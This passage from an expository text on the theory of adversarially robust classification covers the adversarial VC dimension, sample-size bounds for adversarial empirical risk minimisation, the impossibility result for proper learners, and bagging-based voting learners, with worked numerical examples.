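Suppose the sample from the five-example line at budget 1 consists of 1, 4 and 8. The classifier "+1 from 3 up" classifies all three correctly under attack, so its sample risk is 0. The classifier "+1 from 4 up" misclassifies 4 under attack, so its sample risk is 1/3. Adversarial ERM therefore ranks "+1 from 3 up" above "+1 from 4 up", although both have a true risk of 1/5.

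### Uniform convergence

The usual justification for adversarial ERM is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data the sample risk is close to the true risk for all members of H at once. Suppose the two differ by at most ε/2 for every h in H. Then for every h,

L_P(ĥ, R) ≤ L_S(ĥ, R) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h, R) + ε/2 ≤ L_P(h, R) + ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ minimises the sample risk, and the other two hold because the sample risk is close to the expected risk for both ĥ and h. So ĥ has an excess risk of at most ε. Montasser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every earlier guarantee they knew of for adversarial learning relied on this argument, sometimes with a substitute for the 0-1 loss.

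For one classifier fixed in advance, the adversary makes no difference to how quickly the two risks approach each other. The n losses are independent draws of 0 or 1 with mean L_P(h, R), so by Hoeffding's inequality their average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). If H is finite, we can add up these probabilities over all its members, and

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. For a million hypotheses, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 15,300. R does not appear in the formula, so no adversary can make a finite class unlearnable.

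This covers any neural network whose weights a computer stores in a fixed number of bits. But a million 32-bit weights allow 2^(32,000,000) networks, for which the formula requires about 18 billion examples. It gives no finite sample size for infinite classes. As in ordinary learning, we have to count patterns on the sample instead of counting hypotheses, and the adversary can greatly change that count.

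### Corrupted hypotheses

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, in *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, the published version of their 2018 paper, reduce the problem to one without an adversary. They replace each h by a corrupted hypothesis h̃ with three possible outputs:

- h̃(x) = −1 if h(y) = −1 for every y in N(x).
- h̃(x) = +1 if h(y) = +1 for every y in N(x).
- h̃(x) = ⊥ if h gives both labels within N(x).

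The symbol ⊥ differs from both labels, so it counts as an error whatever c is. On the inputs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 of the line, the corrupted version of "+1 from 3 up" outputs −1, ⊥, +1, +1 and +1.

The ordinary risk of h̃ equals the adversarial risk of h. To see this, take any example (x, c). The output h̃(x) equals c exactly when h gives the label c to every input in N(x), so h̃ is right on exactly the examples that h handles. The two losses agree on every example, and averaging over P gives

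L_P(h, R) = Pr[ h̃(x) ≠ c ].

The same holds on any sample. Adversarial ERM over H is therefore ordinary ERM over the class of corrupted hypotheses, on clean test inputs.

We cannot apply the VC dimension to this class directly, because its members have three outputs and shattering is defined for functions with two. Cullina and colleagues use error patterns instead. On n labelled examples, each h produces an error pattern, a list of n entries that are 1 where h fails and 0 where it does not. The adversarial VC dimension, AVC, is the largest n for which some n labelled examples yield all 2^n error patterns as h ranges over H. If there is no largest n, AVC is infinite.

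Without an adversary, AVC equals the VC dimension. For fixed labels, each set of answers the classifier can give corresponds to exactly one error pattern, so there are as many error patterns as sets of answers, whatever the labels are. With an adversary, the number of error patterns can depend on the labels, and the definition maximises this number over labels as well as inputs. The Sauer-Shelah lemma also applies to error patterns, so if AVC = d and n ≥ d ≥ 1, then n labelled examples produce at most (en/d)^d error patterns.

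### From error patterns to a sample size

Cullina and colleagues turn this count into a bound on the excess risk through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Let T be the set of error patterns that H produces on the sample. Toss a fair coin for each example, and let σ_i be +1 or −1 accordingly. The Rademacher complexity of T is

Rad(T) = E[ max over t in T of (σ₁t₁ + … + σ_n t_n)/n ],

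where the expectation is over the coin tosses. If T has a single pattern, the sum averages to zero and so does the complexity. If T contains all 2^n patterns, one of them has its 1s exactly where the coins came up +1, and the complexity is 1/2.

A class that cannot fit noise cannot fit the quirks of a sample either. The derivation has four steps.

1. Imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh examples. The true risk of h is its average risk on S′, so the expected largest gap between true and sample risk is at most the expected largest value of L_S′(h, R) − L_S(h, R) over H.
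2. Exchanging the i-th examples of S and S′ flips the sign of the i-th term in that difference, but it does not change the distribution of the pair of samples. We can therefore insert the random signs σ_i. Splitting the difference into its two halves then bounds the expected largest gap by 2·E[Rad(T)].
3. For one pattern, the average in the definition of Rad(T) exceeds a value s with probability at most e^(−2ns²), once we subtract 1/2 from every entry, which does not affect the complexity. The largest of |T| such averages is therefore typically no bigger than √(ln|T|/(2n)). Massart's lemma confirms that this value bounds the complexity.
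4. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap is rarely far above its mean.

Combining these steps with the count of error patterns, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess adversarial risk of ĥ is at most

√((2d/n) ln(en/d)) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ)), where d = AVC.

This is the bound from ordinary learning with AVC in place of the VC dimension. Solving for n gives the theorem of Cullina and colleagues. For a universal constant C, adversarial ERM comes within ε of the lowest risk in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

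n = C·(d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. So a finite AVC is enough for learnability. The d inside the logarithm is slack, since the bound above needs only log(1/ε) there when ε is small. Cullina and colleagues add that a technique called chaining improves the result further. Chaining groups similar patterns together at several levels of similarity instead of counting each one separately, and it removes the logarithmic factor on d, leaving a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

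### Halfspaces keep their dimension

To use the theorem one has to know AVC. Cullina and colleagues compute it for halfspaces in k dimensions when N(x) = x + B, where B is a closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin. Let V be the largest linear subspace that B contains, which is the set of directions in which the adversary can move without limit. Their result is

AVC = k + 1 − dim V.

A ball of finite radius in an ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 contains no line, so for any finite budget, V is just the origin and the AVC is k + 1, the same as the VC dimension.

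Let w·x + b be the score whose sign is the predicted label, and count a score of exactly zero as an error. Let s(w) be the largest value of w·z over all z in B. The adversary can shift the score by up to s(w) in either direction, so a halfspace classifies (x, c) correctly under every perturbation in B if and only if c(w·x + b) > s(w). The following argument shows that AVC is at most k + 1 − dim V. It varies their argument by leaving w unscaled, so it also covers directions in which the adversary cannot move.

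1. If w is not perpendicular to V, then s(w) is infinite and the halfspace fails on every example. The remaining choices of w and b form a linear space of dimension k + 1 − dim V.
2. Take n labelled examples, with n greater than that dimension, and let u_i = c_i(w·x_i + b). As w and b vary, the vectors u = (u₁, …, u_n) fill a linear space of dimension less than n. Some nonzero vector λ is therefore perpendicular to all of them.
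3. Choose the sign of λ so that its entries add up to at least 0. At least one entry is then positive.
4. Suppose some halfspace handled exactly the examples with λ_i > 0. Then u_i − s(w) would be positive for those examples and at most 0 for the others, and the sum of λ_i(u_i − s(w)) would be positive. But the sum of λ_i u_i is 0, so the whole sum equals −s(w) times the sum of the λ_i, which is at most 0. So no halfspace produces this error pattern.

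The proof of the other direction adapts the proof that halfspaces shatter the origin and the unit vectors. It replaces the unit vectors with points at distance M from the origin, along k − dim V mutually perpendicular directions outside V. Each weight is the label wanted at its point, and b is M/2 times the label wanted at the origin. Every score then has the wanted sign and is at least M/2 away from zero. There are finitely many such w, each with a finite s(w), so for large enough M the adversary cannot flip the sign of any score, and all 2^(k+1−dim V) error patterns occur.

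For a per-pixel budget of 0.01 on scans of 10,000 pixels, s(w) is 100 when all weights are ±1, so this construction needs points more than 200 units from the origin. Real pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The upper bound of 10,001 still applies to real images, but the AVC on them may be lower.

If B is not symmetric, as with the spammer who can add words but not delete them, the adversary can shift scores further in one direction than in the other. The same proof then requires one more example to reach a contradiction, so it shows that the AVC is at most k + 2.

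So for lines in the plane, 10,000 examples still guarantee an excess of at most about 0.10 with 95% confidence against any adversary with a norm budget. For scans of 10,000 pixels, the bound at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 requires about 81 million examples, with or without the adversary.

This is compatible with a finding by Schmidt and co-workers, which Montasser and colleagues summarise, that adversarial learning can need more examples than ordinary learning on specific distributions. For certain pairs of round Gaussians in k dimensions, ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while adversarial learning needs at least order √k/log k. Both numbers are far below k + 1 for large k. AVC governs a sample size that works for all distributions, so an adversary can make an easy distribution harder without raising the worst-case bound.

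### When AVC is smaller than the VC dimension

The subspace V lowers AVC because every halfspace with some weight along V turns into the same corrupted hypothesis, which outputs ⊥ everywhere.

The extreme case is the earlier example of all classifiers against an adversary that may present any input. This class has infinite VC dimension, but corruption leaves only three hypotheses: constant −1, constant +1 and constant ⊥. Each of these classifies two examples with the same label either both correctly or both incorrectly, and none classifies two examples with different labels both correctly. No pair of examples therefore yields all four error patterns, so AVC is 1.

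### When AVC is larger: single points on a grid

Recall the classifiers h_z, which answer +1 only at the list of integers z, and the adversary that may change every entry by up to 1. The VC dimension is 1 because no h_z labels two different inputs +1. For lists of two integers, take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with the label −1. Four choices of z produce all four error patterns:

| z | Corrupted output at (−1, 1) | Corrupted output at (1, −1) | Error pattern |
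|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | ⊥ | −1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | ⊥ | 0, 1 |
| (0, 0) | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1, 1 |

The adversary can turn (−1, 1) into (0, 1) by raising the first entry by 1, but would have to raise it by 2 to reach (1, 1). The same rule, with ⊥ at x_i exactly when entry i of z is 0, gives all 2^k patterns for lists of k integers, so AVC is at least k. (The last sentence of the published proof puts the ⊥ where the entry is 1, which contradicts the formula and the figure beside it.) With the label +1, the only pattern would be the one in which every example is an error.

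Cullina and colleagues note that this weakens their upper bound on the sample size but does not prove that learning needs more data. In 2018 they left open whether an adversary could increase the sample complexity at all. They also remark that one can pick the classifier whose z is all 1s without looking at any data. This works for the k inputs in their proof, but not for every distribution. If all the probability is on (2, 2) with label −1, the adversary can always move the input to (1, 1), so this classifier has risk 1, while the one with z = (0, 0) has risk 0.

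A small repair shows that the class is easy to learn. If the candidates for z are spaced so that their first entries are 3 apart, no input can reach two of them, so at most 1/ε of the candidates are reachable from a set of inputs with probability above ε. Every h_z fails on all +1 examples, so a candidate's excess is at most the probability of the inputs that can reach it. A learner that picks at random among 1/(εδ) candidates therefore has an excess above ε with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it needs 2,000 candidates and no training data, for every k.

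So AVC is not a lower bound on the data a good learner needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that, for 0-1 losses in general, estimating the lowest risk in H from the lowest sample risk takes between C₁ and C₂ times (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of the loss, which here means AVC. The upper bound matches the one from chaining. The lower bound fails on the grid, where the lowest risk is the probability of the label +1 and the lowest sample risk is the share of +1 labels in the sample. Estimating that probability takes order log(1/δ)/ε² examples, however large k is.

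### Linear scores and neural networks

Rademacher complexity also applies to losses that change gradually with a classifier's score. For these losses, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) identifies the complexity of the adversarial loss class as the key quantity and compares it with the complexity without an adversary.

For linear scores and a budget of γ per coordinate, the adversary lowers c(w·x + b) by the same amount on every example, γ times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is at most W for every classifier in the class, the complexity of these worst-case scores exceeds that of the natural scores by at most γW/(2√n). This extra term doesn't depend on the dimension k if W is fixed, but it can grow with k if only the Euclidean length of w is limited, because a vector of length 1 can have absolute weights that add up to √k. With 10,000 pixels,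 a budget of 0.01, 10,000 examples and weight vectors of length at most 1, the extra term is at most 0.005. The standard bound on the natural complexity can be as large as 1 for such images, so the adversary adds little here, but it would matter more for inputs whose length is small compared with √k.

The evidence is less solid for neural networks. Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, study networks whose units each output the sign of a weighted sum. They conclude that a network with E connections has AVC at most of order E log E, which matches the known bound on the VC dimension. Their proof treats each first-layer unit as a halfspace with its own adversary and multiplies the pattern counts of all units. But the adversary must choose one y for the whole network, and the corrupted outputs of single units do not determine what it can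 achieve.

For example, let x = 0 on a line with budget 1, and let one unit output +1 when y > 0.5. Consider two possible partners for it, one that outputs +1 when y < −0.5 and one that outputs +1 when y > 0.6. All three units are corrupted to ⊥ at 0. Suppose the next layer outputs +1 only if both of its input units do. With the first partner, the network outputs −1 throughout N(0). With the second, the adversary can make it output +1 by choosing y = 1. The first layer has the same corrupted outputs in both cases, but the adversarial loss differs, so this argument does not show that the product of counts bounds the network's error patterns, though the bound may still be true.

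Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, object that the AVC approach covers only two labels and the 0-1 loss, which is hard to optimise. They move each example to its worst neighbour and observe that the resulting distribution lies within a fixed Wasserstein distance of P. They then bound the worst risk over all distributions that close to P, using covering numbers, which count the functions needed to approximate every member of a class. This gives bounds for support vector machines and deep networks, and allows more than two labels. However, a Wasserstein limit constrains only the average move, so the quantity they bound can be larger than the adversarial risk. They also assume bounded inputs and a loss that rises at most in proportion to the distance moved. By their account, other work from the same period also covered linear classifiers and networks,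 but one approach was limited to networks with a single hidden layer, and another had an extra factor in its bound equal to the number of classes.

In practice, networks' adversarial performance on training data often fails to carry over to new data. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* cites evidence of severe overfitting, with low adversarial risk on the sample and high risk on the population. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a related finding that further adversarial training can reduce training loss while worsening adversarial performance on new data. Qi and Wilder suggest that the training sets are far too small for the bounds to apply, which is plausible given the numbers above. But sample size alone does not explain the problem, because the same bounds are just as uninformative for ordinary training, where networks generalise much better.

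### Neighbourhoods with few points

If every N(x) has at most m points, with m ≥ 2, AVC cannot be much larger than the VC dimension v. The neighbourhoods of n examples contain at most nm inputs in total, and by the Sauer-Shelah lemma H can label those in at most (enm/v)^v ways. The labels determine the error pattern. If all 2^n patterns occur, then

2^n ≤ (enm/v)^v,

which forces n to be at most of order v log m. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, quote this bound as v log m, though it needs a constant factor in front. As an example, let the adversary turn any one of 10,000 pixels fully black or fully white, or do nothing. Then m is 20,001, and the AVC of halfspaces is at most about 20 times their VC dimension.

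The first bounds for this case were much weaker. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour's *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) gave a sample size that grows like v·m log m. Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on m to little more than log m with an improper learner, but did not know whether adversarial ERM could do as well. The count of labellings shows that adversarial ERM can, because the sample size it needs depends on m only through AVC.

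A construction by Montasser and colleagues shows that the factor of log m in AVC is sometimes unavoidable. It uses r examples with label +1 and disjoint neighbourhoods. For each string b of r bits, it reserves one point in N(x_i) for every i with b_i = 1, and it never reserves the same point for two strings. The classifier h_b answers −1 on its own reserved points and +1 everywhere else. It fails on exactly the examples x_i with b_i = 1, so AVC is at least r. The VC dimension is at most 1, because only one classifier labels any given reserved point −1. Each neighbourhood must contain x_i plus 2^(r−1) reserved points, so r is about 1 + log₂ m.

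The construction depends on errors at isolated points. For a similar class, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that the dimension drops to 1 if the loss ignores errors on a large enough share of random perturbations. But when the loss takes the maximum over N(x) and each N(x) contains infinitely many points, r can be arbitrarily large. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes into one that adversarial ERM cannot learn, however much data it has.

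## Why learners confined to the class can fail

A large AVC undermines the usual justification for adversarial ERM, but another way of choosing from H may still work, as it does for the single points on a grid. However, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that for some class H of VC dimension at most 1 and some nearness relation R, no proper learner (one that must choose from H) can learn H against R, even if it only has to succeed when some member of H has adversarial risk exactly 0.

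The theorem holds even if the learner is given H and R in full, has unlimited computation and can minimise any loss. The only restriction is that it must return a member of H.

### A private error for every classifier

The proof starts from the reserved-point construction used to show how AVC can exceed the VC dimension. The construction has r inputs x₁, …, x_r, all labelled +1, with disjoint neighbourhoods N(x_i). For each r-bit string b, it also has a classifier h_b that outputs −1 only at its own reserved points, one in N(x_i) for each i with b_i = 1.

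For r = 2, let the inputs be x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 on a line, with budget 1. We reserve 0.2 for h₁₀, 3.2 for h₀₁, and both 0.4 and 3.4 for h₁₁.

| Classifier | Label at 0.2 | Label at 0.4 | Label at 3.2 | Label at 3.4 | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | neither |
| h₁₀ | **−1** | +1 | +1 | +1 | x₁ |
| h₀₁ | +1 | +1 | **−1** | +1 | x₂ |
| h₁₁ | +1 | **−1** | +1 | **−1** | both |

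All four error patterns occur, but the VC dimension is 1. To shatter two points, a class needs at least two classifiers that output −1 at the first point, one for each label of the second. In this class, at most one classifier outputs −1 at any given point.

### Why a large AVC is not enough

Here, as on the grid, adversarial ERM can return a classifier that handles the whole sample but fails on every example outside it.

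But the class also contains h₀…₀, which answers +1 everywhere, and a proper learner can return it without looking at any data. On the line, this is the best member of the class under every distribution. Each h_b answers −1 at only finitely many points, and every neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so some point in each neighbourhood gets the answer +1. Every h_b therefore fails on all examples labelled −1, and h₀…₀ fails only on those.

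A large AVC shows only that the sample risk can be misleading for some members of H. A proof that covers all proper learners has to use a class that does not contain the safe choice.

### Forcing the learner to guess

For a fixed sample size n, we use 3n inputs instead of r and let H_n be the subclass of classifiers whose string contains exactly n ones. Each classifier h_b in H_n fails on n of the 3n examples and handles the other 2n. Let P_b be the uniform distribution over the 2n examples that h_b handles, so that h_b has adversarial risk 0 under P_b.

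With n = 1 there are three inputs and three classifiers, h₁₀₀, h₀₁₀ and h₀₀₁, each of which fails on one input. The distribution is uniform over two of the inputs, and the learner sees one of them, say x₁. It can rule out h₁₀₀ but cannot tell whether the distribution's other input is x₂ or x₃. If it returns h₀₁₀, its risk is 1/2 when the other input is x₂ and 0 when it is x₃. When both cases are equally likely, the average risk is 1/4 whichever of the two remaining classifiers it picks.

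The general argument, which follows Montasser and colleagues, has the same form.

1. Choose b at random from the strings with n ones, and draw a sample of n examples from P_b. Let s be the number of different inputs in the sample, which is at most n.
2. Every string that is 0 at all the sampled inputs gives this sample the same probability, so all these strings remain equally likely. An unseen input therefore belongs to the 2n inputs of P_b with probability (2n − s)/(3n − s), which is at least 1/2.
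3. The learner returns a member of H_n, which fails on n inputs. Each of these has probability at least 1/2 of being among the inputs of P_b, and a sampled input certainly is. On average the returned classifier fails on at least n/2 of the 2n inputs, so its average risk is at least 1/4.
4. This is an average over b as well as over samples, so for some fixed b the average risk over samples is at least 1/4. The choice of b depends on the learner but not on the sample.
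5. Let p be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8 under that P_b. Since the risk is never above 1, its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

(The published proof counts only failures on unseen inputs in step 3. That covers learners that handle their whole sample, but a learner could also return a classifier that fails on sampled inputs. Counting those failures too, as above, closes the gap.)

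The bounds of 1/7 and 1/8 are loose. For large n, a sample of n examples contains about 0.79n different inputs. Even if the learner picks a classifier that handles all of them, its risk is close to 0.27 for almost every choice of b and sample.

### One class for every sample size

So far the class depends on n, and a learner with more data can succeed on it because H_n is finite and the formula for finite classes in the realizable setting also applies to adversarial ERM. For n = 10, H_n has 30,045,015 members. Ten examples are too few for any proper learner, but 219 are enough for adversarial ERM with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

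To rule out every sample size at once, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes H_n into a single class H. For each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., they build H_n on a separate group of 3n inputs, with no overlap between any two neighbourhoods. They then change each classifier in H_n so that it also outputs −1 on the original inputs of every other group. H is the union of the changed classes.

The VC dimension is still 1. At most one classifier answers −1 at any reserved point, so no pair that includes a reserved point can be shattered. Two original inputs from the same group always get the same label. Two inputs from different groups never both get +1, because each classifier answers +1 on the original inputs of only one group. All other points always get +1.

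For any proper learner and any sample size n, suppose the data are drawn from group n. If the learner returns a member of H_n, the argument above applies. If it returns a classifier built for another group, that classifier outputs −1 on all the original inputs in group n, so its risk is 1. In either case, for some P_b the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So no proper learner can achieve ε = 1/8 with δ below 1/7 at any sample size, even though some member of H always has risk 0.

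The adversary in this proof can be an ordinary one that moves each input by at most a fixed distance. If we place the inputs at 3, 6, 9 and so on along a line and set the budget to 1, no two neighbourhoods overlap, and each can contain any number of reserved points. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, also note that balls are enough for the counterexample, even in one dimension.

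### What the sample leaves open

Within group n, the sample contains only original inputs. Every member of H_n labels those correctly, so all members have natural risk 0 and ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish them. Their errors occur at the reserved points, which never appear in the data.

The learner knows H and R, so it can work out which classifiers fail on a sampled example, but it can infer little from this about how they do on other inputs. In an ordinary class of VC dimension 1, errors at different points are closely linked, so a classifier that does well on the sample usually does well elsewhere. Here, no two classifiers err at the same point near an input, and a classifier can fail near some inputs and not others in almost any combination.

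The timing of the attack matters too. Suppose the adversary had to fix one replacement for each of the 3n inputs before seeing h. Each replacement would fool at most one member of H_n, so together they would fool at most 3n. For n = 10, that is at most 30 of the 30 million classifiers. An adversary that sees h first can fool every one of them on 10 of the 30 inputs. (This difference is what makes it possible for a majority vote to succeed where its individual members fail.)

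The labels in this construction are all +1, so they do not help, and the learner lacks only the list of inputs that can be drawn from P. Ashtiani and colleagues show that if some member of H has adversarial risk 0, proper learning becomes possible when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs or has enough unlabelled ones. For the joined class, though, no number of unlabelled inputs fixed in advance is enough. Unlabelled inputs are as informative as labelled ones here, so they only enlarge the sample, and the learner would still fail on a larger group.

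### Which classes the theorem covers

The class H was built only to prove the theorem. Nobody would choose it for a practical task, because its classifiers make errors at scattered points unrelated to the shape of the data. We could widen each reserved point in group n to a tiny interval, so the proof does not depend on errors at single points, but the class would be just as contrived.

A proper learner can fail even in tolerant learning, which makes the task easier by comparing the learner's risk with the lowest risk in H against slightly larger balls. Ashtiani and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a class of VC dimension 1, in Euclidean space of any dimension. The construction above shows why if we spread the original inputs further apart and keep all reserved points inside the smaller balls. The best classifier then still has risk 0 against the larger balls, and the learner still has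 to guess.

The result does not apply to halfspaces when the set of allowed changes is convex and symmetric, because their AVC is then no larger than their VC dimension. For a given halfspace, the change that lowers the score most is the most damaging one for every +1 example, so the halfspace cannot have a separate hidden error near each input. Cullina and colleagues prove the bound on AVC even for halfspaces that may give different labels to different points on their boundary, provided both sides stay convex. Adversarial ERM, which is a proper learner, therefore succeeds, as *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) explains.

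The theorem also does not apply to finite classes, which adversarial ERM can always learn. But n examples are not enough for a proper learner to learn the finite piece H_n, and ln |H_n| is at most about 1.91n. So a proper learner can need a sample proportional to ln |H|, even when the VC dimension is 1, and that sample may be far too large to collect.

### The cost when neighbourhoods are finite

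When every neighbourhood contains at most m points, adversarial ERM succeeds, but its sample-size bound includes a factor of log m. Montasser and colleagues observe that their construction makes this factor unavoidable for some classes if the learner must be proper.

In H_n, each original input x_i needs one reserved point for every string that has a 1 in position i and n − 1 ones elsewhere, which makes C(3n − 1, n − 1) points. For n = 10, each neighbourhood contains 10,015,006 points including x_i, and ten examples are too few. In general, if each neighbourhood contains m points, log₂ m is at most about 2.76n, so a proper learner can need more than about 0.36·log₂ m examples to reduce its risk to 1/8 with high probability. At a fixed ε and δ, this lower bound matches the upper bound for adversarial ERM up to a constant factor when the VC dimension is 1.

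How much this matters depends on the adversary. If it can turn any one of 10,000 pixels fully black or fully white, log₂ m is about 14. If it can raise each pixel by one brightness level, lower it by one, or leave it alone, m is 3^10,000 and log₂ m is about 15,850. Against the second adversary, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which 5,700 examples are too few for any proper learner.

Improper learners do not need this factor. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues removed the dependence on m, but with a much worse dependence on the VC dimension. The learner in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* avoids this worse dependence in the realizable setting.

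### What it means for adversarial training

Hanneke and Shaeiri treat adversarial ERM as a formal version of adversarial training. Since a trained network belongs to the class defined by its architecture, adversarial training is a proper learner for that class. It is still proper if we change the loss, add a penalty on the weights or stop training early, so the theorem still applies on a class like H.

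Montasser and colleagues concluded that researchers should consider improper methods, such as bagging and other ensemble methods. They were thinking of the overfitting of adversarially trained networks. The bagging paper links the theorem to this overfitting more directly, describing the one as mirroring the other, and suggests that adversarial training and uniform convergence alone may not guarantee robust learning.

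The theorem does not show that this is why networks overfit. For each learner and sample size, its proof uses a distribution constructed to make that learner fail, whereas nobody chose the distribution of photographs to do this. The proof also requires a class in which classifiers that make no errors near the sample can make errors near almost any combination of other inputs. The 2019 paper leaves open whether there is such a gap between proper and improper learning for any interesting class of neural networks, such as the networks of one architecture with bounded weights.

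The overfitting may have other causes. Schmidt and co-workers' lower bound for pairs of spherical Gaussians also applies to improper learners, so an ensemble could not remove the need for extra training data there.

Whether a learner is proper also depends on the class we compare it with. The classifier that outputs +1 everywhere has risk 0 under every distribution used in the proof, but it is not in H. If we added it, a proper learner could return it and succeed on all those distributions. A network designer can likewise enlarge the class, for instance by letting several trained networks vote, and still measure the result against the best single network.

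## Improper learners that succeed for every class of finite VC dimension

A learner that may return a vote among members of H can learn every class H of finite VC dimension against every relation R. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019, in the same paper that showed proper learners can fail, but their learner may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Two preprints from August and September 2026 showed that much simpler voting learners need at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning does.

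### How votes cancel private errors

The three classifiers h₁₀₀, h₀₁₀ and h₀₀₁ each output −1 only at their own reserved point, near one of three inputs labelled +1. At least two of them output +1 at any point, so their majority vote outputs +1 everywhere and classifies all three inputs correctly, even after the adversary perturbs them.

The adversary has to present a single y in N(x), and every voter labels that y. The vote therefore fails on (x, c) only if at least half of the voters mislabel the same member of N(x). A hundred classifiers that each mislabel some member of N(x) can still form a vote that labels all of N(x) correctly, provided that each one errs on a different member.

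The learner needs voters that make different errors, because a vote among identical classifiers does no better than one of them alone. The 2019 learner and both 2026 learners produce such voters by running adversarial ERM on different parts of the training sample. In the realizable setting, a voter makes no error anywhere in the neighbourhood of an example it trained on, so only voters trained without a sampled input x_i can err in the neighbourhood of x_i.

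### Boosting and compression

The sample size in the 2019 result depends on the dual VC dimension d\*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. Each input x is treated as a function that labels each hypothesis h with h(x), and d\* is the largest number of hypotheses that these functions can label in every possible way. If H has VC dimension d, then d\* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Some classes reach that value, but for halfspaces d\* is of order d.

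In the realizable setting, the learner of Montasser and colleagues works as follows.

1. It runs adversarial ERM on every subset of s training examples, where s is of order d. The results are the candidates for the vote.
2. It replaces each training example (x_i, c_i) by all the altered examples (y, c_i) with y in N(x_i). There may be infinitely many, but the learner can treat two of them as the same if every candidate is right on both or wrong on both. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, applied with inputs and hypotheses swapped, at most about (e²n/d)^(d·d\*) kinds remain.
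3. It then uses boosting, a method that combines weak classifiers into a strong one. In each round it puts weights on the altered examples and picks a candidate whose weighted error is below 1/3. It then raises the weights of the altered examples on which that candidate errs. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right on every altered example.
4. It keeps only about d\* of the chosen candidates. A random selection of that size preserves the majority on every altered example with positive probability, so a suitable selection exists.

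Step 3 requires a candidate with weighted error below 1/3 for every weighting. For any given weighting, ordinary PAC theory guarantees s altered examples such that any member of H that is right on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of the s lies in the neighbourhood of some training example. Adversarial ERM on those training examples returns a classifier that is right throughout their neighbourhoods, and therefore on all s altered examples. Step 1 has already produced this classifier.

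The final vote handles the whole training sample, but that alone does not guarantee low risk on new data. The guarantee comes from sample compression. Anyone who knows the right j training examples, in the right order, can reconstruct the vote by running adversarial ERM on groups of s, and j is of order d·d\*. There are at most n^j ordered choices of j examples. A vote built from one such choice with risk above ε handles the other n − j examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−j). As with finite classes, adding up these probabilities gives a sample size, here of order

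(d·d\*/ε)·log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

For a class with d = 20, d·d\* can be as large as 42 million.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues adapted an earlier reduction by David, Moran and Yehudayoff. The learner finds a largest subset of the sample that some member of H classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, then boosts until the majority vote does the same on that subset. The vote then fails on no more training examples than the best member of H does, and a compression argument again extends the guarantee to new data. The sample size is of order d·d\*/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

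In February 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues still described the best known learners as needing a number of samples exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had made one partial improvement in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2022). They obtained an error rate linear in the VC dimension for a learner that receives the unlabelled test examples along with the training data, but they measured that learner against a more restrictive notion of the lowest adversarial risk.

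### Bagging adversarial ERMs

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains one procedure on many random resamples of the data and lets the results vote. Kasper Green Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner (Extended Abstract)* that bagging ordinary ERM achieves the optimal sample size for ordinary realizable learning. In August 2026, Omar Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* did the same for adversarial ERM. The learner repeats three steps:

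1. Pick a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1, and take the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run adversarial ERM on the draw.

After a number of repetitions of order d\* + log(1/δ), it returns the majority vote. In the realizable setting, order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough for an adversarial risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

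In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate with a different resampling scheme they call binomial bagging, which keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2. They also obtained (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. No learner can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor for all relations at once, because under the identity relation the problem is ordinary learning, which already needs that many examples.

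Both papers were still preprints in early October 2026, with no correction found. Montasser reports using AI tools, ChatGPT Pro and Codex, to develop several ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from an iterative process involving the AI models ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The realizable rate has two different proofs, found independently, and the core of the September proof is short enough to check by hand.

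### At most 60d errors

Suppose some member of H classifies all n training examples correctly under every perturbation allowed to the adversary. For each set A of positions in the sample, let h_A be the classifier that adversarial ERM returns on the examples at those positions. ERM must always return the same classifier for the same examples. The exact form of binomial bagging takes the majority vote of the classifiers h_A over all 2^n sets A.

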